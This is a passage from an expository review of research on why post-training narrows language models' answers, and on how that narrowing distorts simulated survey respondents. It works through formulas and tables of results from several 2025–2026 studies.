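SFT's share of the narrowing is largest in the census, where a base model's irrelevant replies make it look far from other models. Such replies can distort the results much less in Jang and colleagues' study, where the targets have only two or five options, and SFT and DPO contribute about equally. The census therefore probably overstates how much SFT narrows the choice of answer, and Parikh's own ranking test also suggests this.

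Preference tuning may also matter more for long replies than for single words. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared OLMo 3's replies with Tülu 3's after each stage. The average distance between their embeddings was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning, so DPO reduced it by about a third. The two models' sentences and vocabulary also became more alike during DPO. These results are consistent with the census, because two models' essays can become more similar while each model still names the same tree as before.

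SFT alone is therefore enough to narrow a model's answers, and DPO often narrows them further, sometimes by just as much. The final stage, reinforcement learning, usually narrows them little more in these models. It could matter more in the leading commercial models, which may well go through much more reinforcement learning.

### Where Elias and the lighthouse come from

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tried to trace a default to particular training examples. They collected 20,000 stories from four models, using requests as plain as "Write a story". Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. "Lighthouse" and "Elias" are among 11 recurring words, along with "Mara", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker", and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of the 11.

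One of the four models was an OLMo model, and OLMo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could count the same words there. These are the rates per million words:

| Text | "Elias" | "Lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|
| Published novels | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pretraining data | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 10.1 |
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 3,005 |

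Of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data, only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% for SFT, 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small number of examples had a disproportionate influence. They suggest that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the other stories, but they did not test this.

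The count of 3,053 is too high because the 11 words include "baker" and "mayor", which can appear in any story. But it may also make the examples look rarer than they effectively are, because three quarters of the stories come from a collection of real chatbot conversations, and many of the users probably specified the characters they wanted. The default depends on how often Elias appears when the request specifies nothing, and that share could be much higher. The DPO figure is also incomplete, because DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected replies, and Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected replies, DPO would do little to make them more common in the model's stories.

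*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) calls this work an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. That goes too far, since nobody has retrained the model without those stories to see whether the name Elias disappears. In the paper's own tests, Elara and Elias were still among the recurring names in stories from 20 models, and two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average.

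Parikh found a similar pattern for "serendipity". When asked to pick a word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it, but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of these show a model using software tools, including a simulated random-word generator that returns "serendipity" more often than any other word. As with Elias, the link is a correlation, but both cases suggest that SFT can promote an answer that the base model rarely gives. Later stages can weaken such a default. The share of "serendipity" fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning.

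### Releases that became less conformist

Later training can also undo some of the conformity. DeepSeek's v3-0324 and v3.2 share a base model, but v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits on the census and v3.2 scored 3.23. According to DeepSeek's documentation, v3.2 came from continued training and a new reinforcement-learning recipe. Outsiders can't tell which of these changes raised the score. The increase didn't carry over to the two v4 models, which scored 1.89 and 1.81 bits.

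Most of the difference between v3.2 and v3-0324 is in how widely v3.2 samples. At a temperature of 0, the gap shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. At the normal setting, v3.2 gave an average of 3.6 different answers in eight attempts, compared with 2.1 for v3-0324.

Between Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5, the score rose from 1.19 to 1.98 bits, but the average number of different answers in eight attempts rose only from 1.4 to 1.5. Sonnet 5.5 gives the same answers as other models less often, but it repeats its own answers almost as much as Sonnet 5 did. Someone who needs varied answers from a single model would benefit from the change in DeepSeek but hardly at all from the one in Claude.

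## Why would post-training favour the most typical answer?

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model's answers narrow, but not why. An explanation has to cover both why the answers concentrate at all and why they so often concentrate on a typical one, such as "oak", when training could just as well have led to "birch".

### One reference reply per prompt

An SFT example pairs a request with a single reply. Training makes that reply more probable, and since the probabilities of all replies add up to 1, the others lose probability, even if they are just as good. For an answer of one token, a training step of size $\eta$ pushes the scores like this:

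$$z_{\text{ref}} \to z_{\text{ref}} + \eta\,(1 - p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad z_j \to z_j - \eta\,p_j$$

Suppose a model is asked to name a tree and gives "oak" a probability of 50%, "maple" 30% and "birch" 20%, and the reference reply is "maple". After one step with $\eta = 1$, "maple" has 56%, "oak" 28% and "birch" 15%. Real steps are far smaller and change the model's parameters, not the scores directly, but they move the probabilities in the same direction. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, point out that SFT gives no positive signal for any valid answer except the reference, but add that it doesn't necessarily collapse a model's answers.

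Post-training doesn't have to favour the most typical answer, because the training data may contain many similar requests with different replies. If the reference is "maple" in one example and "oak" in the next, the first pushes the model towards "maple" and the second towards "oak". Averaged over many examples, the push on each answer is its frequency among the references minus its current probability, so it is zero when the two are equal. One reply per prompt is therefore enough to teach a varied distribution, as long as the replies to similar prompts vary. The model's answers become less varied if the training replies come from a narrow source, or if it trains for so long on so few examples that it memorises them.

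Khan and colleagues saw signs of memorisation when they fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. The average penalty on the training replies kept falling, to 0.04 after 5,000 steps. On reference replies to problems outside the training set, it fell to 0.44 after 1,000 steps but then climbed to 0.98. The model still got slightly better at solving problems during that time, so the rise came from overconfidence about how a solution should be written rather than a loss of problem-solving ability.

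They also compared SFT with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers:

| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 100 | Entropy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 48.1% | 62.0% | 2.45 |
| After SFT | 62.4% | 66.0% | 0.85 |
| After reinforcement learning | 63.5% | 73.9% | 1.35 |

Some of the drop in entropy is desirable, because a mathematics problem usually has one right answer and a model that makes fewer mistakes will vary less. But the two trained models were about equally accurate on one attempt, so accuracy can't explain why the SFT model's answers were so much less varied. The SFT model also gained less from having 100 attempts, but it still solved more problems than the base model despite the narrowing.

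None of this explains why the model's favourite answer should be the typical one. SFT trains the model towards whichever answer is most common in the reference replies. If most of those replies were "birch", the model would learn to say "birch".

### When fine-tuning makes answers more varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, worked out when SFT should leave a model too narrow and when it should leave it too varied. They measure variety by the probability that two independent answers match, $C(q) = \sum_x q(x)^2$. If $p$ is the distribution the training examples come from and $q$ is the fitted model's distribution, the average error over many training runs has three parts:

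$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)] - C(p) = \underbrace{\text{variance}}_{\ge 0} + \underbrace{\lVert b\rVert^2}_{\ge 0} + \underbrace{2\,p\cdot b}_{\text{either sign}}$$

The variance is how much the fitted probabilities differ from run to run, and $b$ is the difference between the average fitted distribution and the target.

Random variance between training runs can make every model too narrow, even when the models are correct on average. Suppose the target is a fair coin, and half the training runs produce a model that outputs heads 70% of the time, while the other half produce one that outputs tails 70% of the time. The average is exactly fair, so $b = 0$, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

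The last term can outweigh the other two. If the target is 90% heads and the model has only reached 60%, two of its answers match each other 52% of the time, compared with 82% for the target. The model's answers are too varied because it hasn't yet learned how lopsided the target is.

Both errors appeared when Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random parameters were too varied when trained on the least data and mostly too narrow when trained on more.

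They then fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had started out with far too little variety in their answers, with two answers from the same model matching 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people in the same demographic group. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio for all four models was within 10% of 1 on every survey. Small training sets could raise the ratio, as with the fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, which started closest to the human level but reached 2.22 on one survey before coming back down.

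On programming problems, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on human solutions brought all four closer to the human level.

So SFT doesn't inevitably cause narrowing, and can even reverse it. But these experiments used many people's answers to the same question, which developers of assistants rarely have. A ratio of 1 also shows only that the model's answers match each other as often as people's do, and they could still be the wrong answers. In the theory, a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$ guarantees similar matching probabilities, but not the reverse. This divergence is the part of the pretraining penalty that a perfect predictor avoids, and the gap between $C(p)$ and $C(q)$ can't be larger than its square root. If the divergence is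 0.01 nats, for instance, the two matching probabilities differ by at most 0.1.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute post-training's preference for typical answers to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text even when the alternatives are equally good. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily read text to be truer and better. If raters carry these habits into their work, preference tuning will reward conventional replies.

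For a given prompt, Zhang and colleagues split the reward for a reply $y$ into three parts:

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $u(y)$ is how good the reply really is. The second term is the reply's familiarity, measured by the probability that a base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives it. The weight $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ is noise that depends only on the prompt.

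RLHF then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term penalises the tuned model for moving away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) goes through the standard solution. For one prompt, treat the probability of each reply as a separate variable and add a multiplier $\lambda$ to make the probabilities sum to 1. At the maximum, the derivative for every reply is zero:

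$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal tuned model gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. DPO's target distribution has the same form, so the argument applies to DPO too.

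When Zhang and colleagues put their biased reward into this formula, the familiarity term becomes another copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, raised to the power $\alpha/\beta$. The noise is the same for every reply and cancels out. The result is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If all the answers are equally good, only the power matters. When $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3. For the model that gives "oak" 50%, "maple" 30% and "birch" 20%, the cubes of these probabilities are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing by this sum gives "oak" about 78%, "maple" 17% and "birch" 5%. This is the same as lowering the temperature to one third, except that training has built it into the model.

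#### The evidence from ratings

To test whether $\alpha$ is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies, each pair matched on prompt and correctness rating. The reply to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both ±0.07.

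The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of preferences in RLHF, turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning a comparison. Under this model, with an $\alpha$ of 0.57, a reply whose tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as another's wins 64% of the time. This bias is moderate, but preference tuning can magnify it.

The test shows a clear link between probability and helpfulness ratings, but it does not show that raters like familiar text for its own sake. Two replies can be equally correct even if one is rambling, incomplete or badly written. A base model may well assign that reply a lower probability, and raters would be right to mark it down. Matching the pairs on clarity and completeness as well would make the evidence for a familiarity preference much stronger. The replies also answered ordinary requests, so the result is weak evidence about whether a rater would prefer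 "oak" to "birch".

The estimate also doesn't fit directly into the formula, which needs the log-probability of a whole reply, because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average per token. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.57 would raise the probability of a one-token answer to the power 6.7. For a reply of 100 tokens, the average is the total divided by 100, so the power would be only 1.06. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect but doesn't establish how strong it should be.

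The bias could also come from the reward model, which predicts raters' choices and is usually built from a language model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may score text higher for matching the style of its base model, regardless of quality. This would have much the same effect as a positive $\alpha$, even if the raters had no preference for typical answers. The paper adds that the bias is hard to remove because style and content are hard to separate in the score.

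### A narrow target without biased raters

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself is to blame. They start from the same solution, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, and compare two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

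Small differences in reward become large differences in probability when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.001$, one of the values they discuss, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 22,000. A model that reaches this target perfectly will almost always give the top-scoring answer. Better training algorithms wouldn't help, because this narrow distribution is what maximises the objective.

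If two answers have the same reward, such as two solutions that a program marks correct, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ therefore doesn't make a good answer that the reference model rarely gave more likely relative to an equally good one that it gave often.

This table shows the formula applied to the three trees. In the last column, the reward model happens to score "birch" 0.2 higher than the others, and $\beta$ is 0.05.

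| Answer | Reference model | Equal rewards | Typicality bias (power 3) | Slightly higher reward for "birch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 50% | 50% | 78% | 4% |
| Maple | 30% | 30% | 17% | 3% |
| Birch | 20% | 20% | 5% | 93% |

When rewards are equal, the target is exactly as varied as the reference model, so the paper's title is a little too strong. The objective preserves any narrowness that was already there, and only a difference in reward can add more. But the last column shows that a small difference is enough. A reward model trained on noisy human choices will hardly ever give three trees exactly the same score, and the tree that happens to score highest can overtake the one that was most likely under the reference model.

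Equal rewards may still narrow the answers in practice, because a real model can't always reach the ideal target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. Suppose a model says "oak" half the time, names other real trees 48% of the time, and names something that isn't a tree 2% of the time. Ideally, training would remove only the mistakes. If the model can't learn to do that, it might have to choose between staying as it is, with an average reward of 0.98, and always saying "oak", with a reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of $0.69\beta$. For any $\beta$ below about 0.029, always saying "oak" is better. Always saying a rarer tree would carry a larger penalty, so "oak" is also the best single answer to collapse to.

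Without any KL penalty, a model that always gives one good answer earns the same expected reward as a model that varies between equally good ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that models trained this way will collapse to a single answer even under idealised conditions, so poor exploration and weak regularisation cannot be the only causes.

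### Do tuned models keep their base model's favourites?

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the gaps between answers but never changes their order. If typicality bias were the whole explanation, a tuned model's most probable answer would always match its base model's. The same would be true if the whole explanation were reinforcement learning with equal rewards.

Models' choices of number mostly contradict this. In small ranges the favourites carry over, with 3 and 7 leading both before and after tuning. But when the range is 1 to 30, only three of Ansari's 15 pairs keep the same favourite. That is no better than chance, because 17 and 15 are popular both before and after tuning, so shuffling the tuned models' favourites among the pairs would produce about 3.5 matches on average.

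In many of the base models, the most common number was barely ahead of the others, so a slightly different prompt might have changed which came first. But three of them answered 17 more than 15% of the time, several times as often as if every number were equally likely. Tuning raised this to 96% in Qwen3 8B, and cut it to 0.3% in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.04% in Qwen3 1.7B.

Gemma 3 4B changed in the opposite direction. Its base version gave 17 a probability of 3.1% and 5, its most likely answer, 6.0%. Cubing those probabilities would put 17 even further behind 5, yet the tuned model almost always answers 17. A higher reward for 17 could explain this. If all the other numbers had equal rewards, 17 would need an advantage of about $11.3\beta$, or 0.56 at a $\beta$ of 0.05. But this explanation is hard to refute, because some set of rewards could make any number the favourite. Testing it would require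 checking the reward model's score for each number.

#### Which model is being sharpened?

The prediction may fail because it uses the wrong starting point. Zhang and colleagues let one base model stand for both what raters find familiar and what the KL penalty holds the tuned model to. In practice, preference tuning usually starts from the SFT checkpoint. If raters' sense of the familiar still follows the base model, the formula for equally good answers becomes

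$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

The most likely answer can then differ from the base model's, because SFT may have changed the ranking of answers first. This fits the account by Samanta and colleagues, in which SFT selects one of the base model's many distributions and later stages concentrate it. For random colours and one-word metaphors about time, they couldn't identify which base distribution SFT had selected, so they used the average distribution after SFT. The later stages still moved probability towards the most common answers in that average, as sharpening would predict.

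They could also predict which answer Tülu 3 would settle on from a distribution produced by OLMo 2's base model. They take this to suggest that the choice depends on the task and on language data in general. But both model families come from the Allen Institute for AI, and similar post-training examples could explain the result just as well. A stronger test would compare models from two developers whose post-training has nothing in common.

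Category words fit the simple prediction better than numbers do. The base models in Parikh's study already ranked the census favourite above its main rivals in 56% to 68% of categories, but preferred another popular answer in the rest. This supports the prediction only indirectly, because the census favourite is the most common answer across 105 models and may not be the favourite of the assistant built on that base model.

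"Serendipity" shows why the starting point matters. It was the most common word in OLMo 3.1 32B after SFT, so sharpening the SFT distribution should have made it more common, but its share fell at both later stages. The two-model formula can explain this fall, because the base model never produced "serendipity" and a strong preference for familiar words would make it less likely. But the formula could also explain a rise, depending on the size of $\alpha/\beta$, which nobody has measured for this model.

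#### Narrowing without preference data

The Mistral model that Jang and colleagues tested began giving a narrower range of answers without any known RLHF, but raters could still have influenced it indirectly. Developers often use an existing assistant's replies as SFT examples. If preference tuning had narrowed that assistant's answers, the new model would learn to imitate them.

The examples could also contain human habits directly. Ansari suggests that post-training data may pass on how people choose numbers, but says this cannot be checked because none of the tested models has public post-training data. That seems to be wrong for OLMo 2, one of the tested models, whose full training pipeline is public according to Jang and colleagues. Researchers could count the "random" numbers in its SFT examples and see whether 17, the number the tuned model picks most often from 1 to 30, is already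 the most common.

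## What goes wrong when models stand in for survey respondents?

Narrow answers are most harmful when researchers use a model in place of many survey respondents. Argyle, Busby and colleagues proposed this use, now called silicon sampling, in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They tested whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce the opinions of particular groups of Americans.

### The standard procedure

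A researcher writes a short description, called a persona, from a real survey respondent's recorded characteristics, such as age, education and party. The model receives the persona and a survey question and gives one answer. The researcher repeats this in a separate call for each simulated respondent, then pools the answers as if they came from a poll.

A model can stand in for survey respondents only if it gives each answer $V$ the probability $P(V \mid B)$, the share of people fitting the description $B$ who would give that answer. Each call is then like asking one of those people, picked at random.

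People who share a profile usually disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of the people with a certain profile agree with a statement and 40% disagree. A model that always gives the profile's most common answer will agree every time. If every other profile is split the same way, the simulated poll will show 100% agreement instead of 60%. That is a total variation distance of 0.40 from the real poll, even though the model was right about what most people in each group think.

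Real people mostly give the same answer when asked a question twice, so a model that does this is not necessarily at fault. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares test–retest reliability, where 1 means perfect consistency. Its pooled figure from published human studies is 0.78, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.93 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.20 scored 0.79. But a survey has to capture the differences between people, and according to *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), repeated calls to a model only vary around one fixed judgment.

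### One hundred personas and one hundred questions

Jang and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 questions from OpinionQA, a benchmark based on Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Each question had a five-point answer scale. They wrote 100 personas from six characteristics (race, sex, age, education, income and party), and GPT-4o answered every question once as each persona, at a temperature of 1. On average, 46% of the pooled answers to a question would have to change to match the public's.

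To check whether each call was a random draw, they repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. In 57, the answer never changed. In 80, including those 57, more than 90% of the calls gave the same answer.

The personas might not have matched the people surveyed, since different Pew surveys have different respondents. To check this, Jang and colleagues drew 100 actual respondents for each question and described them by the same six characteristics. The distance was 0.48, no better than before.

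GPT-4o described public opinion much more accurately than it simulated it with personas. When it was asked in a single call, without personas, for the percentage of the population that would choose each answer, the distance fell to 0.22. Even on the 25 questions where its descriptions were worst, they were closer to the real answers (0.34) than the pooled personas were (0.49).

Some studies need a separate answer from each respondent, so Jang and colleagues also tried varying the prompt from one persona to the next. They used four orders for the answer options, three wordings of the question and three positions for the persona. This cut GPT-4o's distance by 21% with the same number of calls, and it helped three small open-weight models even more:

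| Model | Standard personas | Varied prompts | One call for the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

### Opinions or page layout?

Almost any added spread will bring a collapsed set of answers closer to a real one, so the improvement doesn't prove that the new answers are more realistic. Changing the option order is a particularly suspect way to add spread. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models, without personas, and found that all the models were biased for or against whichever answer was labeled "A".

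Averaging over different option orders, to cancel out the effect of order, moved the models' answers towards an even split. An even split is roughly right for a question about a person's sex, but badly wrong for one about whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months, because most people answer no. On average, the models' answers were no closer to the census than to a uniform distribution. Many of the 43 models were old or small base models, but tuning did not remove the pattern.

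Shuffling the options could therefore make a simulated survey look more varied only because the layout determines some of the answers. Jang and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. When the prompts were varied, the correlation across questions between the simulated and real gaps between Republicans and Democrats rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The simulated gap also pointed in the right direction for 76% of questions, up from 64%. Random noise alone should have blurred the differences between the parties. Changing only the spacing, punctuation and opening words of the prompt had practically no effect.

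It is unclear why reordering the options changes an otherwise fixed answer. A new order may more easily change the answers of personas that were already close to choosing something else. If so, varying the prompt would reveal leanings that don't show up with a single prompt.

### When the persona decides the answer

A longer persona might help, because it describes fewer people. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested personas that included personal values as well as demographics. They based each of 14,000 simulated respondents on a real participant in the European Social Survey, then compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. The first row of the table shows how much answers vary between profiles, with the total variance of the human answers set to 1.

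| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the profile's average answer | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Effective dimensions of the 15 answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

A person's profile explains only about a fifth of the variance in real answers, and the rest comes from differences between people with the same profile. In the models' answers, the profile explains most of the variance. For Gemini the share was about 70%, which implies that the total variance of its answers was about 89% of the human total. A check on overall spread would therefore find little wrong with Gemini, even though its answers vary far too much between profiles and far too little within them.

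The simulated answers were closer than real people's to the average answer for their profile, but they predicted individual answers poorly. Even perfect knowledge of every profile's true average would give a correlation of at most 0.44 with individual answers, and the models fell well short of that. Calling the model repeatedly doesn't recover individual differences either, because the variation between calls was only 12% as large as the human variation that the persona leaves unexplained.

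The models also relied heavily on a few details of the persona. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third for people. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most influential detail, the second most influential one took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. More detail may therefore make simulated respondents more predictable without making them more like individuals. Suchecki and Florès cite a set of 19 studies of "digital twins" built from rich data about specific people, in which the average correlation between the twins' answers and those people's answers was only about 0.2.

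Simulated respondents' answers to different questions are also too strongly correlated. The last row of the table shows the estimated number of independent patterns in the 15 answers, which is about half as high for models as for people. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with a 2024 survey of Americans and likewise found much stronger correlations among the models' answers to 52 attitude questions than among people's. A political scientist using the simulated answers would find more consistent ideologies than the public has.

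Checking one question at a time misses this problem. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) instead measures how far each real person's full set of answers is from that of the most similar simulated respondent. In the main tests, every model did worse than a program that picked each answer separately at random, using the percentages of real people who chose each option. That program should be easy to beat, because it ignores all connections between a person's answers.

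### Variety within and between people

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked for differences between simulated people in how they understand words. In an earlier experiment, people had twice picked the colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". If everyone has the same vague idea of a word's colour, one person's two choices should be about as far apart as the choices of two different people. If people have their own associations, each person's choices should be closer together. The score for a word $w$ is the average difference between these two distances over $S$ people:

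$$d_w = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}}(s) - \Delta E_{\text{population}}|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$\Delta E$ measures how different two colours look. People averaged 15.82. Murthy and colleagues simulated 150 people with each of ten small open-weight models, and none came close to that score. Models with preference tuning usually scored the same as or lower than similar models without it. Personas raised the scores less than putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question.

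That last result is weaker than it looks, because the score also rewards randomness. Suppose every simulated person picks black or white by tossing a coin each time, and the two colours are 100 units apart. Two people's choices are 50 apart on average, while one person's choices are either 0 or 100 apart. The score is $50/\sqrt{2}$, or about 35, even though the people are identical. Scrambled text may only have made the models more erratic. Their low scores are still convincing, since this flaw could only have made the models look more varied.

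In a second test, people and language models judged which of two things was more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. For people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most language models were far below both figures and showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals. All ten language models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current systems.

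*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more extreme lack of variety. In the experiment, model-driven agents and 120 people played a game in which players contribute tokens to a shared pot. Each player first saw how much a leader had contributed and whether the leader had chosen the amount or been forced to give it. The agents' responses reportedly varied 20 to 300 times less than people's.

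The paper gives this range in a single sentence and doesn't specify whether it refers to variances or standard deviations. If it refers to variances, the standard deviations were about 4 to 17 times smaller. Either way, the gap is much larger than in *BehaviorBench*, where leading models reproduced 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. The range therefore shouldn't be applied to surveys in general.

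In the same experiment, the agents' mean contributions across the six versions of the game had a correlation of 0.915 with people's. But the leader gave 2, 5 or 8 tokens, and any player who roughly copies the leader will produce a high correlation over six averages. The agents copied the leader more than people did (a standardised effect of 0.79, compared with 0.49 for people) and responded less to whether the leader's contribution was forced (0.10, compared with 0.25).

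### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Simulated respondents are cheap enough to survey in large numbers, but a larger sample averages out only the errors that differ from one respondent to the next, not the errors they share. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) points out that simulated people who come from the same model necessarily share its knowledge. If the model overestimates support for a policy, most of its personas will probably lean the same way.

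Suppose each of $n$ answers has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two answers have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the average combines $n$ individual variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

For $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent answers, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

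$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 simulated respondents carry as much information as 9.9 independent ones. Adding more hardly changes this, because the effective size can never exceed $1/\rho$:

| Correlation of errors | 100 respondents | 1,000 respondents | 10,000 respondents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
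| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 independent respondents and about 31 points with ten.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured much higher correlations, from 0.50 to 0.93, when a model rated the same item ten times. Ten ratings therefore held as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The model rated the items without personas. Personas should make answers less alike, so the correlation in a simulated survey could be a good deal lower.

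If simulated answers share an error, a researcher can detect it only by comparing them with answers from real people. The error moves all the simulated answers in the same direction, so they can agree closely and still be wrong. The usual margin of error also shrinks as the answers become more alike, which makes a sample with too little variety look especially precise.

### What simulated respondents can still do

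Shared errors matter less when a researcher wants to know the difference between two groups. If a model overestimates support for a policy by ten points in both groups of an experiment, the error cancels out when the researcher subtracts one result from the other.

This may be part of the reason models predict experiments fairly well. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants, had GPT-4 simulate the participants, and calculated 469 effects from its answers. The predictions were strongly correlated with the real effects and about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed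 high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorisation can't explain it.

However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. A study planned around its predictions would therefore recruit too few participants, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If the prediction is twice the real effect, the study will have only a quarter of the participants it needs.

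A model can also get the average right but the distribution wrong. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an unpublished 2010 experiment on instant-noodle purchases in South Korea, which they are unlikely to have seen in training. The models reproduced the differences between conditions reasonably well. But for the number of packs people bought, none did better than a baseline that used the overall human distribution for every condition. Some models with accurate averages matched the human distribution less closely than the baseline did.

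Results also depend on the researcher's choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) varied the settings of simulated surveys and compared the results with human data. The settings that most often beat a prediction from half of the human sample mostly used little or no demographic information, even though the method relies on personas to represent different groups.

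#### Life stories from base models

Some of the failures may come from using tuned assistants. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a base model. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that GPT-3's answers to an American election survey varied about as much as people's, with a median ratio of 0.99 between their standard deviations. This doesn't show that the right personas gave the right answers.

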